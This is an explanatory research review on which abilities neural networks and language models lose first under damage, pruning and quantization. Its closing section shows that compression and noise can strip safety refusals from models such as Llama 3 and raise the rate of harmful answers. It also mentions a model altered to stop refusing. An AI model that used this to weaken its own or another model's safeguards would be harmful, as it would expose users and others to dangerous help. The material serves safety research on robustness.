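- **Entrenchment.** Early learning shapes a network while its weights still change easily, and later learning has to fit around it.
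- **Dependence.** Later skills use earlier ones, so damage to an early skill harms the later ones too.

Entrenchment is the only explanation in which the order of teaching itself causes the fragility. The explanations therefore predict different results if a trainer were to swap the order.

### Strong patterns come early and last longer

The strength explanation has the clearest mathematics, worked out for a very simple kind of network. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) analyses networks in which each unit only adds up its weighted inputs. Adding a hidden layer doesn't let such a network compute anything new, but it changes how the network learns.

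*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) describes a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One pattern in the data separates animals, which move, from plants, which don't. Finer patterns separate the bird from the fish and the tree from the flower. A pattern's strength, s, reflects how much of the data it accounts for, so the split between animals and plants is stronger than the finer ones.

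The network represents each pattern as the product of two weights, one leading into the hidden layer and one leading out of it:

a = w1 × w2

Training raises a from a tiny starting value, a0, towards s. Each weight changes in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error, s − a. If the two weights are equal, a therefore grows at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a) / τ

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. Solving this equation gives the time at which the pattern reaches half its final strength:

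t = (τ / 2s) × ln((s − a0) / a0)

With a0 = 0.01, the network learns a pattern of strength 4 in about 0.75τ and a pattern of strength 1 in about 2.3τ, which is about three times as long.

It is easy to add damage to this model. After training, both weights equal √s, so they are 2 and 2 for the strong pattern and 1 and 1 for the weak one. Suppose that damage lowers every weight by 0.1. The strong pattern falls from 4 to 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.61, a loss of about 10%. The weak pattern falls from 1 to 0.81, a loss of 19%. More generally, if noise adds small amounts e1 and e2 to the two weights, the pattern changes by a share of roughly

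(e1 + e2) / √s

so a pattern a quarter as strong suffers twice the relative error.

In this model, a pattern's weakness makes it both slower to learn and more fragile, so learning it late doesn't cause the fragility. If a trainer taught the weak pattern first, added the strong one later and then trained on both for long enough, the network would end up with the same two strengths, and the weak pattern would still be more fragile.

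In a network with no hidden layer, patterns can differ in fragility even when they take the same time to reach half their final strength. Each pattern has a single weight, and all of them reach that point at about 0.69τ. But lowering each weight by 0.1 weakens the strong pattern by 2.5% and the weak one by 10%.

With a hidden layer, two networks can still behave identically but differ in fragility because their training started from different weights. Saxe and colleagues showed that w1² − w2² never changes during training, so weights that start out unequal stay unequal. Weights of 4 and 1 give the same strength as 2 and 2, but lowering each weight by 0.1 leaves 3.9 × 0.9 = 3.51, a loss of 12%, compared with 10% for 2 and 2.

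Real networks are more complicated, although Saxe and colleagues found the equations roughly matched learning in one nonlinear network. In *The Early Word Catches the Weights*, Smith, Cottrell and Anderson trained a small nonlinear network to reproduce 200 random patterns, all available from the start. The patterns it learned later had larger errors at the end, with a correlation of 0.75 between learning time and final error. The patterns it learned first tended to be those most similar to the rest of the set, as the strength explanation predicts.

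Part of that correlation may arise because Smith and colleagues stopped training once the network had learned 98% of the patterns, when it had only just learned the last of them. However, the early patterns had lower errors throughout training. The experiment measured errors in an undamaged network, so it shows that late patterns were less secure but not how quickly damage would remove them.

The calculation with noise also doesn't carry over directly to further fine-tuning. The rare images in Maini and colleagues' study were weakly supported and learned late, yet the network forgot them slowly because the new data didn't contradict them.

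It isn't clear whether refusals are strong or weak in this sense. They make up a small share of the training data, but they are very regular, since a model can give much the same reply to thousands of different requests. Late training can also leave a weak trace for other reasons, such as weight changes small enough to disappear in rounding.

### Early learning may shape the network

To test entrenchment, an experimenter has to vary when an item enters training without varying how regular or frequent it is. Ellis and Lambon Ralph (2000), in *Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity*, did this with a network of 100 input units, 50 hidden units and 100 output units. The network's task was to turn each of 200 random patterns into a slightly altered copy. They trained it on 100 "early" patterns for 250 passes through the data, then added 100 "late" patterns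 and continued training on all 200.

The network produced the early patterns more accurately than the late ones, even after 100,000 passes, when it had seen them only about 0.3% more often. All the patterns were random, so the early set was no more regular than the late set. Neither frequency nor regularity can easily explain the difference in accuracy.

In another simulation, Ellis and Lambon Ralph presented a quarter of the patterns in each set ten times per pass and the rest once. Errors were lowest for frequent early patterns and highest for infrequent late ones, so order and frequency both mattered. According to Smith and colleagues' description of the work, only extremely high frequency could offset the disadvantage of being introduced late.

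Ellis and Lambon Ralph also lesioned the network, which affected early and late patterns differently. This may simply be because the early patterns had lower error before the lesion, much as early-learned words may already be more secure before a stroke.

The advantage comes from a loss of plasticity, meaning that the network becomes harder to change. Each unit in this kind of network has an output, y, between 0 and 1, and training changes the weights leading into it in proportion to

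y × (1 − y)

Backpropagation scales each weight change by the slope of the unit's activation function, which is y(1 − y) for a sigmoid unit with output y. This slope is 0.25 when y is 0.5, but only about 0.05 when y is 0.95. *Age of Acquisition Effect* explains that a new network has small random weights, which keep its units near the middle of their range, so early patterns can change the weights easily. These changes push many units towards 0 or 1, and the same error on a late pattern then produces a much smaller weight change.

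Early patterns keep their advantage only if the network keeps training on them. Without that training, catastrophic forgetting gives the late patterns the advantage instead. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* places entrenchment and catastrophic forgetting at opposite ends of one continuum. Entrenchment preserves earlier learning at the expense of new learning, and catastrophic forgetting does the reverse.

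Language models mostly use units whose outputs don't flatten out at both ends, so they may not lose plasticity in quite this way. But *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) reports that standard image classifiers also gradually lose the ability to learn when trained on new data for long enough. That makes entrenchment more plausible in large networks, though a network that learns new things poorly won't necessarily lose them first when damaged.

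### When early learning doesn't matter

The main objection to entrenchment is that it depends on what the network is learning. Zevin and Seidenberg (2002), in *Age of Acquisition Effects in Word Reading and Other Tasks*, trained a network to pronounce written English words and presented some of them more often early in training. These words had an advantage at first, but it didn't last. But when the early and late words shared little spelling or sound, the early words kept an advantage.

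Learning to read one word often helps with reading another. A network that can read "cat" and "dog" needs to learn almost nothing more to read "cot", because its letters sound the same as they do in those words. Naming objects is different, since knowing the words for a cat and a dog doesn't help with guessing the word for an anchor.

Lambon Ralph and Ehsan (2006), in *Age of acquisition effects depend on the mapping between representations*, compared these cases using the same network as Ellis and Lambon Ralph. The early patterns had a large advantage when the link between input and output was arbitrary, as it is between an object and its name. The advantage was very small when patterns shared parts that mostly kept the same output, as letters mostly keep the same sound. The late patterns entered after 750 of 5,000 passes, so the network was trained on the early ones about 18% more often,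 but this was true in both cases and can't explain the difference between them.

Lambon Ralph and Ehsan found the same contrast in 44 students. One group named 80 pictures and the other read the pictures' names aloud. The first group named pictures with early-learned names 226 milliseconds faster than those with late-learned names, a difference of about 20% of the average naming time. The second group read early-learned and late-learned names at about the same speed.

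Other models give mixed results. Monaghan and Ellis (2010) trained a reading network on a vocabulary that grew gradually, as it does for children learning to read, and found that the network learned early words more robustly. *Input and Age‐Dependent Variation in Second Language Learning* describes a network that learned a second language less well when it started late, but caught up given enough input. People often don't catch up. In the human study that the model simulated, one person scored only 58% on a grammar test after 25 years of exposure to English, while the model reached about 90%. Loss of plasticity in a simple network may therefore be too weak to explain the human pattern by itself.

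In the human evidence, the effect of order is also hard to separate from that of frequency. An influential experiment had matched early-learned and late-learned words for frequency, but when Zevin and Seidenberg checked them in a larger and more varied collection of text, the early words were more than four times as common. They also analysed three large sets of data on reading and word recognition, and found that age of acquisition had no significant effect once they controlled for frequency, length, imageability and similar properties.

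Refusal is probably more like reading than naming. By the time safety training starts, a language model can already interpret requests and usually distinguish the dangerous ones. It mainly has to learn a new response to them, so starting late may be only a small disadvantage.

### Critical periods

A more extreme form of entrenchment is a critical period, a stage early in development when poor experience does permanent harm. A cataract in infancy can leave a child with poor vision in one eye even after surgeons remove the cataract, whereas an adult's vision usually recovers after the same surgery.

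In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained image classifiers on blurred photographs to imitate a cataract. They varied how long the blur lasted, then trained every network on sharp images for another 160 passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and its final error could be three times as high as normal. In another experiment, they blurred the images for only 40 passes, starting at different points in training. This did the most harm when it began about 30 passes into training and almost none when it began much later.

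The effect doesn't require biological changes like those that close critical periods in animals. It also appeared in several network designs and with a constant learning rate, so the usual practice of taking smaller steps later in training can't fully explain it. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) extends the finding to the class of networks that Saxe and colleagues studied. The order of training can evidently have a lasting effect on some linear networks, even though it doesn't change the final strengths in the simple case above.

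But Achille and colleagues also found that some changes to the training data have no critical period. Networks first trained on upside-down images or swapped labels recovered quickly once training switched to normal data. Blur removes fine detail, so the network's early layers don't learn to detect it. Swapping labels leaves those layers useful and changes only what the network does with their output. Teaching a language model to refuse a request it used to answer seems more like changing a label than sharpening an image.

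These experiments measured how well networks finally learned, not what they lost under later damage. Achille and colleagues also tracked Fisher information, which measures how much a network's output changes when its weights change slightly. It rose sharply early in training, then fell while accuracy was still slowly improving. By this measure, networks become less sensitive to small random weight changes later in training. Networks first trained on blurred images kept a higher value even after the images became sharp, so poor early training may leave a network more fragile as a whole. But this value is a total for the whole network and can't show which abilities would fail first.

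### Later skills may need earlier ones

Chang, Monaghan and Welbourne (2019) distinguish entrenchment from a second effect of early experience, in which later learning builds on what the learner already knows. The dependence explanation is based on this second effect. Jakobson's argument about speech sounds was a special case, in which fricatives require everything that stops require and something more.

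Suppose that solving a word problem requires a model to understand the question, add and multiply. If damage spares each of these components with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that the model can still solve the problem is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

Each component survives 90% of the time, but the skill that needs all three survives only 73% of the time. A skill that needed ten would survive 35% of the time. As in Jakobson's case, the calculation doesn't depend on when anything was learned.

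The 73% figure depends on the components failing independently. If the same damage always destroyed all three or none of them, the skill would survive 90% of the time, as often as any one component. If failures were independent but the model had two separate ways to solve the problem, each with its own three components, at least one would survive about 93% of the time, making the complex skill slightly more robust than a single component.

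Dependence can also strengthen early skills. For example, someone who learns to multiply gets more practice at adding. *Age-of-acquisition affects object recognition and compound word identification* describes a related theory of vocabulary, in which people attach new concepts to a network of those they already have. Early concepts end up near the centre with many connections, which should make them harder to forget. In that case, an early skill would survive partly because of what the person learned afterwards.

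The dependence explanation, like Jakobson's, predicts that damage can never remove an early skill and spare a later one that depends on it. *Parallels and Divergences in the Acquisition and Dissolution of Language* (Caramazza, 1994) gives several cases that seem to contradict this prediction. Some people with Alzheimer's disease progressively lose the meanings of words but still produce well-formed sentences, although children learn what words mean before they can build sentences. Other patients have trouble producing nouns but not verbs, although children learn nouns first. One patient could say "play" as a verb but not as a noun.

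These cases suggest that producing verbs doesn't depend on producing nouns, even though it comes later, but they don't refute dependence in general. Two skills can appear in a regular order because one is harder or less common, so a researcher needs separate evidence that the later skill depends on the earlier one.

Models learn to refuse dangerous requests late in training, but refusing doesn't clearly depend on more components than answering does. To refuse, a model has to understand the request, recognise the danger and choose to decline. To answer usefully, it has to understand the request, recall several facts and combine them correctly. Suppose refusing needs three components, answering needs five, and each component independently has a 90% chance of surviving damage. Refusals would then survive 73% of the time and useful answers 59%. A damaged model could therefore lose the ability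 to give dangerous help before it stopped refusing.

### Swapping the order

These explanations can all be true at once. To separate them, a researcher could train some networks on behaviour A first and others on behaviour B first, then train every network on both until the end. Each behaviour would get the same amount of data in both orders. The researcher would then add noise to the weights.

Strength and dependence both predict that the same behaviour would break first regardless of which was taught first. Entrenchment predicts that the order of loss would change with the order of teaching, at least when A and B have little in common. To distinguish strength from dependence, the researcher would have to check individual damaged networks to see whether the complex skill ever survives the loss of one of its supposed parts.

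| Explanation | Prediction if the order of teaching is swapped | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | The behaviour with weaker support in the data still breaks first | Two behaviours have equal support and equal answer margins, but the one taught later breaks first in both orders |
| Entrenchment | The behaviour taught later breaks first, whichever it is | Two unrelated behaviours break in the same order however they are taught, even with continued practice on both |
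| Dependence | The behaviour that needs more components still breaks first | The complex behaviour survives in a network that has lost one of the components it supposedly needs |

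## Which abilities does a language model lose first when it is compressed or damaged?

If the strength explanation is right, different kinds of damage should first remove much the same abilities, those with weak support in the training data. Wang and Bagci provide the most detailed evidence on this for language models. Other studies of compression disagree about which abilities are lost first, partly because they score abilities differently.

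### One order for many kinds of damage

Wang and Bagci damaged eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families. Four of their seven kinds of damage were random: adding noise to the weights, setting some weights to zero, disabling some units and removing some layers. The other three were compression methods used in practice. Wanda and SparseGPT prune the weights that seem to matter least on a sample of text. GPTQ quantizes the weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the rounding.

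The researchers tested the models on 16 tasks with 300 questions each. Some tasks were simple, such as adding two-digit numbers, naming a capital city or copying a nonsense word. Others came from standard tests of science, reading and common sense. The researchers asked every question in four answer formats and evaluated more than 1,100 damaged versions of the models. They registered their main predictions in advance, each with a threshold the result had to meet.

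They described the damage with a simple equation:

c = exp(−n × h)

Here c is the chance-corrected score, h is the strength of the damage, and n is the fragility of a task in a given answer format. When h = 0.5, a task with n = 0.5 keeps 78% of its score, and a task with n = 2 keeps 37%. When h = 1, they keep 61% and 14%.

In this equation, more damage lowers every score but never changes the order of the tasks. It fitted each combination of model and damage fairly well, accounting for 70% to 95% of the variation. A good fit under one kind of damage doesn't show that another kind would produce the same order, so the researchers estimated the fragilities separately for each kind and compared them.

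The same abilities tended to be fragile across types of damage and across models. Within a model, the median correlation in fragility between two kinds of random damage was 0.90. Between random damage and the three compression methods it was 0.875, even though those methods choose what to remove or adjust based on its effect on text. Between different models under the same random damage, median correlations ranged from 0.83 to 0.91.

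Abilities declined in a regular enough order to predict the effects of compression. Wang and Bagci estimated a compression method's strength from four tasks, then combined it with the fragilities they had measured under random damage to predict accuracy on the other twelve. Their predictions were typically off by 11 or 12 percentage points, compared with 20 or 21 when they assumed that every ability declined equally. Fragilities measured in other model families worked almost as well. The error exceeded the registered target of 10 points, but two runs of the same random damage also differed by about 12 points, which leaves little room for improvement.

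### What makes an ability fragile?

A task's answer margin was the best single predictor of its fragility, explaining a median of 63% of the variation between tasks. Controlling for the margin lowered the agreement between models from 0.95 to 0.68, while controlling for the undamaged model's accuracy lowered it only to 0.92.

A short argument explains why the margin matters. Damage shifts the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by unpredictable amounts, and the model still gives the right answer if the shift is smaller than the margin. The chance of survival therefore depends on the margin, m, divided by the typical size of the shift, s. For this to be consistent with the equation above, in which n depends only on the task and h only on the damage, both must follow a power law:

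n ∝ 1 / m^β and h ∝ s^β

Wang and Bagci estimated β at about 2 for the typical model, though it ranged from 0.7 to 3.1. If β is 2, halving the margin makes a task four times as fragile, which is the difference between the two tasks in the example, with n = 0.5 and n = 2. Wang and Bagci did this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than their registered tests.

Among facts that a model knew before the damage, those whose answers were common in the training text survived longer. This was true of both science questions and capitals, with a median correlation of 0.38, and the effect appeared under all seven kinds of damage. A lookup task served as a check. The model only had to find three-digit codes in its prompt, and how often those codes appeared in the training text barely mattered (0.08).

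Knowledge of capitals that appear often in the text survived longer, even among countries mentioned equally often, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.70. The frequency of the country had almost no effect once the frequency of the capital was held constant. When damaged models gave a wrong answer, they usually named a more common capital than the right one, much as errors drift towards familiar words in semantic dementia.

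Fragility depended most on how much the model had to write, but much of that effect came from strict scoring. When the researchers accepted the right answer anywhere in the output, writing the answer twice was 1.9 times as fragile as choosing it from a list, down from 8 times under strict scoring. They tested four explanations for why writing the answer twice was the most fragile format, and none fully accounted for it.

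### Where the order breaks down

The registered predictions failed in two important places. Within each model, GPTQ removed abilities in roughly the same order as random damage, but the order under GPTQ was barely correlated between models (median correlation 0.095). This comparison covered only six pairs of models, each with at most a few usable GPTQ settings. Still, Wanda and SparseGPT produced correlations above 0.9, so the failure may come from how GPTQ compensates for rounding.

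The other failure concerned long answers. Wang and Bagci tested four models on mathematics with written working, programming, instruction following and function calling (writing a command for other software). They compared each task's position in the order of fragility under noise with its position under Wanda. The position stayed roughly the same in 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model, short of the 12 required. Mathematics with written working became more fragile under Wanda in three of the four models.

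In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, however, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compressed twelve models and found no fixed order of loss among mathematics, programming and answering questions that combine several facts. They measured the probability the model assigned to a reference answer, whereas Wang and Bagci checked whether the model answered correctly. A model can assign a lower probability to somebody else's worked solution and still reach the right result. Two of the three abilities also involve long answers, for which Wang and Bagci did not find a stable order either.

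The order in which abilities fail may also depend on where the damage is. Wang and Bagci removed a block of layers near the end of the model instead of layers chosen at random. Only three models gave usable results, but in all three the order matched the order under noise less closely than the orders under random forms of damage matched one another. In one model there was no match, with a correlation of −0.04. Roll and colleagues also found that the language problems depended on which components of a model they damaged. The shared order therefore seems to hold for damage spread through a model, and more concentrated damage can change it.

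The form of the damage can matter too. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded the numbers that pass between a model's layers, rather than its weights. In some settings, a few very large values made the rounding steps so coarse that most small values became zero. This harmed the model's ability to find information in its prompt far more than random noise of the same size did.

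Some changes to the weights improve a score. Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, changed how evenly each weight matrix amplifies its input across different directions. Making the amplification much less even tended to harm language understanding and deduction. Making it slightly more even raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems from 32% to 55% when the model had to answer without showing its working. The researchers picked the best of nine settings using the same test, which exaggerates the gain somewhat, but an increase this large is unlikely to be luck. An ability that scores poorly in the undamaged model is therefore not necessarily the first to be lost.

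Even under random damage, the order describes whole tasks much better than single questions. The losses on individual questions under two different random damages correlated only weakly, with a median of 0.26, although losses from two runs of the same damage correlated little better. The forecast was also less accurate under mild compression, the kind people are most likely to use. When models kept at least 85% of their ability, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.55 to 0.65.

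### Does compression spare knowledge and remove reasoning?

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, concluded that compression largely preserves factual knowledge while damaging reasoning and instruction following. They compared pruning, quantization and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. When they used Wanda to prune half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, the model kept 84% of its original knowledge score on average, but only 40% of its reasoning score.

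Most of the knowledge tests were multiple choice, and the scores were not corrected for guessing. The table corrects some of the results, assuming a 25% chance of guessing right on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 0% on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. The figures are percentages of the undamaged model's score. "2 of 4" pruning removes two of every four neighbouring weights.

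| Model and compression | MMLU, uncorrected | MMLU, corrected | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPTQ at 4 bits | 100 | 100 | 93 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SparseGPT, half removed | 79 | 64 | 48 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wanda, half removed | 66 | 43 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wanda, 2 of 4 | 45 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SparseGPT, 2 of 4 | 46 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Wanda, half removed | 93 | 90 | 87 | 56 |
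| Qwen 2.5 7B, Wanda, 2 of 4 | 76 | 63 | 45 | 12 |

Under the heaviest damage to Llama, the apparent advantage of knowledge over mathematics disappears once guessing is taken into account. After 2-of-4 pruning with Wanda, the model keeps 45% of its MMLU score and 6% of its GSM8K score, but the remaining MMLU score of 27.6% is barely better than guessing. Under milder damage, allowing for guessing shrinks the gap between MMLU and GSM8K, but most of the gap remains. MATH-500 scores still fall much more than MMLU scores in most rows, so guessing explains only part of the conflict.

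The correction also affects a result that seemed to favour reasoning. Performance on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, appeared more robust than performance on the mathematics tests, and von Rad and colleagues suggested this was because GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice. Llama's score on it fell from 33.3% to 23.3% after pruning with Wanda. Guessing would give 25%, so the pruned model lost all of its small advantage over chance.

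Correcting for chance doesn't remove the difference in answer format. The models had to write several correct steps to solve a mathematics problem, but only had to pick an option on MMLU. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Compression*, found a similar pattern within a single test of instruction following, where compressed models still followed individual instructions more reliably than they satisfied every instruction in a request. A task that requires several parts to be right can look more fragile even if no separate ability has broken.

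Some of the ability that seems lost may only be harder to reach. Ning and colleagues measured how often a model solved a programming problem on its first attempt and how often at least one of 100 attempts worked. Pruning considerably reduced success on the first attempt, but models could still produce some of the working programs with more attempts.

Models tend to fail sooner on harder problems even when the answer format is the same. Ruikang Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that quantized reasoning models failed at harder mathematics first, and this ranking held up in Wang and Bagci's audit because all the problems required the same kind of answer. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) also found that models collapsed under milder compression on harder tests. The pattern may be less regular for quantization than for pruning. *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023) found that the harm from pruning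 rose steadily with task difficulty, while the harm from quantization did not.

The damage from pruning also depends on the text used to estimate which weights are important. For Wanda and SparseGPT, this is usually ordinary web text. When von Rad and colleagues used reasoning problems with SparseGPT instead, the pruned Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 37% to 55%, and it still did well on the knowledge tests. Part of the apparent fragility of reasoning therefore came from keeping the wrong weights. The same change did not help quantized models.

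How well an ability survives compression can depend more on how the model was trained than on what the ability is. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared two versions of OLMo-2-1B that differed in a middle stage of training. One used AdamW, a standard training algorithm, and the other used a method that favours weights that can change slightly without much harm to the model. After quantization to 4 bits, the AdamW version kept 49% of its GSM8K score and the other version kept 83%. Both kept about 90% of their MMLU score after correction for chance. The two versions started with nearly equal GSM8K scores, 44.0% and 42.5%, so neither the task's difficulty nor its place in training easily explains the difference.

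### Does compression remove rare facts first?

In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues reported that compression mainly hurt image classifiers' ability to recognise rare and unusual images. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) notes that studies of language models have often described a similar loss. The evidence on factual knowledge, however, is mixed.

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found the opposite. They applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion weights and sorted factual questions by the popularity of their subjects. The models always scored highest on popular subjects, but they usually kept a larger share of their original score on obscure ones, most clearly when pruning removed a fixed number of weights from every small group.

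Wang and Bagci offer two reasons for the disagreement. Wu and colleagues grouped questions by the popularity of the subject rather than the answer, and in the capitals task only the answer's frequency mattered. Wu and colleagues also compared whole groups of questions, and some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses, because damaged models tend to keep guessing common answers.

Lucky guesses can hide how much knowledge a model has lost. Suppose a model answers "politician" whenever it doesn't know someone's occupation. It correctly answers 10 of 100 questions about obscure people, 4 from knowledge and 6 by luck, and 40 of 100 questions about famous people, 36 from knowledge and 4 by luck. Damage then removes half of what it knew about obscure people and 30% of what it knew about famous ones, but doesn't change its guesses. The model still gets 8 of the 10 obscure answers right (80%)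 and about 29 of the 40 famous ones (73%), so its knowledge of obscure people looks better preserved even though it lost a larger share of that knowledge.

Lucky guesses may not be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues also measured how many of a model's originally correct answers became wrong. After they removed 5% of Llama's layers, it lost 19% of its correct answers about obscure subjects and 38% to 40% of those about better-known ones. Lucky guesses could still account for some of that difference, but Wang and Bagci did not test the idea on these data. Wu and colleagues found a less consistent order on a second set of questions, so their result may depend on the test.

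Other evidence suggests that rare facts are more fragile. Sathyanarayanan and Xu took questions that a model answered correctly before quantization and checked whether three other models could answer them. After quantization, the model failed six to eight times as often on questions that none of the others could answer as on questions that all of them could. Different quantization settings and random noise of the same size caused largely the same failures. When only one model answers a question correctly, the answer may sometimes be a lucky guess, which almost any disturbance could undo. But each model lost three to seventeen times as many correct answers as it gained, so most of the change was a real loss rather than random changes in guesses.

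Ning and colleagues found the same tendency when they compared broad academic knowledge with knowledge of particular characters and public figures. Models kept the academic knowledge better, and the gap widened when the researchers pruned the models. They did not correct the scores for chance, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

These findings help explain why facts seem fragile in some studies and robust in others, since a test of common facts and a test of obscure ones can give opposite impressions of whether knowledge survives. Ajay Jaiswal and colleagues reported in 2024 that pruned models lost the ability to recall facts before the ability to use information in the prompt. Sathyanarayanan and Xu's results partly agree. In the best settings, models lost 10% to 23% of their accuracy when they had to recall an answer, but at most 6% when a short passage contained it. Wang and Bagci, however,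 found that the capitals of well-known countries were among the most robust things they tested, while MMLU's knowledge questions were more fragile than the average task.

### Did the models lose what they learned last?

Wang and Bagci did not record when their models learned anything. Models probably learn common facts earlier than rare ones, and they may have larger margins on what they learned early. But frequency and margin are at most proxies for the order of learning. Suppose two facts each appear a thousand times in the training text, one spread evenly through it and the other only in the last tenth. The model must learn the second one late, even though both are equally common. Maini and colleagues' image classifiers also learned rare examples late without necessarily forgetting them quickly, so frequency can affect learning and forgetting differently.

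No published study seems to have recorded when a language model learned each ability and then damaged the finished model to see which abilities it lost first. Liu and colleagues tracked when abilities appeared, using about 20 saved copies of each model from the first trillion tokens of training. They found that models usually learned a combined task, such as changing a verb's form and then capitalising it, after learning its parts. Cheng and colleagues pruned and quantized copies of the Pythia models from three stages of training. They found that the amount of training helped predict how much pruning would harm mathematics and programming, but did not determine when each ability had appeared.

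Liu and colleagues' models learned simple facts about the world before multistep arithmetic. Wang and Bagci's models could recall well-known capitals for longest, and lost the ability to do long sums before short ones. This fits the claim that abilities learned last are lost first, but long sums are also harder, and the results can only be compared loosely because the two studies had no models in common.

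Instruction following offers a rough test of whether abilities trained later break first, since developers train it heavily after pretraining. In Wang and Bagci's study, it was in the most robust quarter of the abilities measured, in all four models and under both noise and Wanda. This may overstate how well it survived, because a damaged model can meet some instructions by accident, such as a limit on length. UniComp used a different instruction-following test and found mixed results. After Wanda removed half of the weights, Llama kept 73% of its instruction-following score and 43% of its corrected MMLU score, while Qwen kept 84% and 90%, respectively. The undamaged models passed less than a third of the instruction-following test, so a few changed answers could noticeably shift the percentages.

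## Do safety behaviours fail before other abilities under compression and noise?

The evidence on refusals is mixed, as it is for instruction following. In some models, compression removes many refusals but hardly affects general ability. In others, it reduces neither, or it reduces general ability more than refusals. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers score safety.

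### Llama 3 under noise and quantization

*Aligned but Fragile* tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmful requests and 11 ordinary language tests, before and after several perturbations. The researchers stored the model's weights in 4 bits, and added noise to the weights and to the activations, which are the numbers that pass between layers. In one condition, they rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits.

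Comparing the losses requires a floor for each score, which is the score expected once the ability is gone. For the general tests, 31% is a reasonable floor because another model in the study scored that after quantization had all but destroyed it. The study did not measure how often Llama answered harmlessly before safety training, so the table shows two possible floors for safety, 0% and 50%. The table counts an answer as harmful if it was flagged by Llama Guard 3, a model that detects unsafe content.

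| Perturbation | Harmful answers | General ability kept | Safety kept, if zero is 0% | Safety kept, if zero is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4-bit weights | 18% | 93% | 89% | 76% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 37% | 68% | 69% | 31% |
| Weight noise, weak | 11% | 92% | 97% | 94% |
| Weight noise, medium | 15% | 85% | 92% | 83% |
| Weight noise, strong | 22% | 78% | 85% | 66% |
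| Activation noise, level 1 | 12% | 92% | 96% | 91% |
| Activation noise, level 2 | 19% | 80% | 88% | 74% |
| Activation noise, level 3 | 37% | 70% | 68% | 30% |
| Activation noise, level 4 | 63% | 56% | 41% | 0% |

If a safety score of 0% counts as total loss, safety declined less than general ability at every strength of weight noise, but if 50% counts as total loss, safety declined more under medium and strong weight noise. Safety declined more under both assumptions only with 4-bit weights and at the two highest levels of activation noise.

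The measured rate of harmful answers also depends on the detector. At the highest level of activation noise, a detector from the HarmBench safety test flagged answers to 23% of requests as harmful, while Llama Guard flagged 63%. For Qwen2-7B, which quantization nearly destroyed, the HarmBench detector flagged none, Llama Guard flagged 72%, and a rule that counts every answer as harmful unless it starts with a standard refusal flagged 100%. The model was probably too damaged to give useful help. When only its weights were quantized to 4 bits, Qwen2-7B lost about 6% of its general ability, and its rate of harmful answers fell slightly, from 31% to 28%.

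In another experiment, the researchers gave Llama 100 more steps of safety training. Storing the weights in 4 bits then raised harmful answers from 6% to 8%, compared with 8% to 18% without the extra training. Although this was the model's most recent training, it made the safety behaviour more robust. Another ten steps, using a method that tests each change on slightly disturbed weights, removed the remaining effect of 4-bit storage, as measured by Llama Guard. The amount and method of safety training apparently can matter more than how late it comes.

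### Safe answers and correct answers

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, compared four quantization methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They asked each model 1,067 provocative questions and used another AI model to judge whether the answers were safe. Its judgments matched those of human evaluators 92% of the time. They also asked factual questions, each with three passages, one of which contained the relevant information.

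The researchers also tested a version of Llama modified to no longer refuse. It still gave safe answers to 63% of the questions, so 63% serves as a rough zero point for Llama's safety score. The table shows the percentage of each original score that the quantized models kept.

| Method | Llama, safe answers | Llama, safe answers with a zero of 63% | Llama, correct answers | Mistral, safe answers | Mistral, correct answers |
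|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4 bits | 96 | 88 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 100 | 101 | 96 | 90 | 72 |
| QUIP#, 4 bits | 91 | 71 | 97 | 94 | 97 |
| QUIP#, 2 bits | 91 | 70 | 90 | 83 | 96 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 96 | 86 | 95 | 92 | 95 |

With the adjusted zero, Llama's safety fell further than its factual accuracy under four of the five settings. The exception was QUIK, which in Mistral reduced correct answers far more than safe ones. A factual test with the answer in the prompt is also a demanding comparison, because using supplied information is one of the abilities that quantization harms least.

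Kharinaev and colleagues chose Mistral as a model without safety alignment, so its results are hard to attribute to the loss of late safety training. Mistral still lost more of its safe answers than its correct ones in four of the five settings. Answering a provocative question safely requires some judgement about what the question is asking for, and quantization may have damaged that judgement.

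Some output that looks unsafe is just broken. In a human evaluation, compressing Llama to 2 bits with QUIP# raised the share of unsafe answers from 7% to 13%, and the share of gibberish or repetitive answers from under 1% to 6%.

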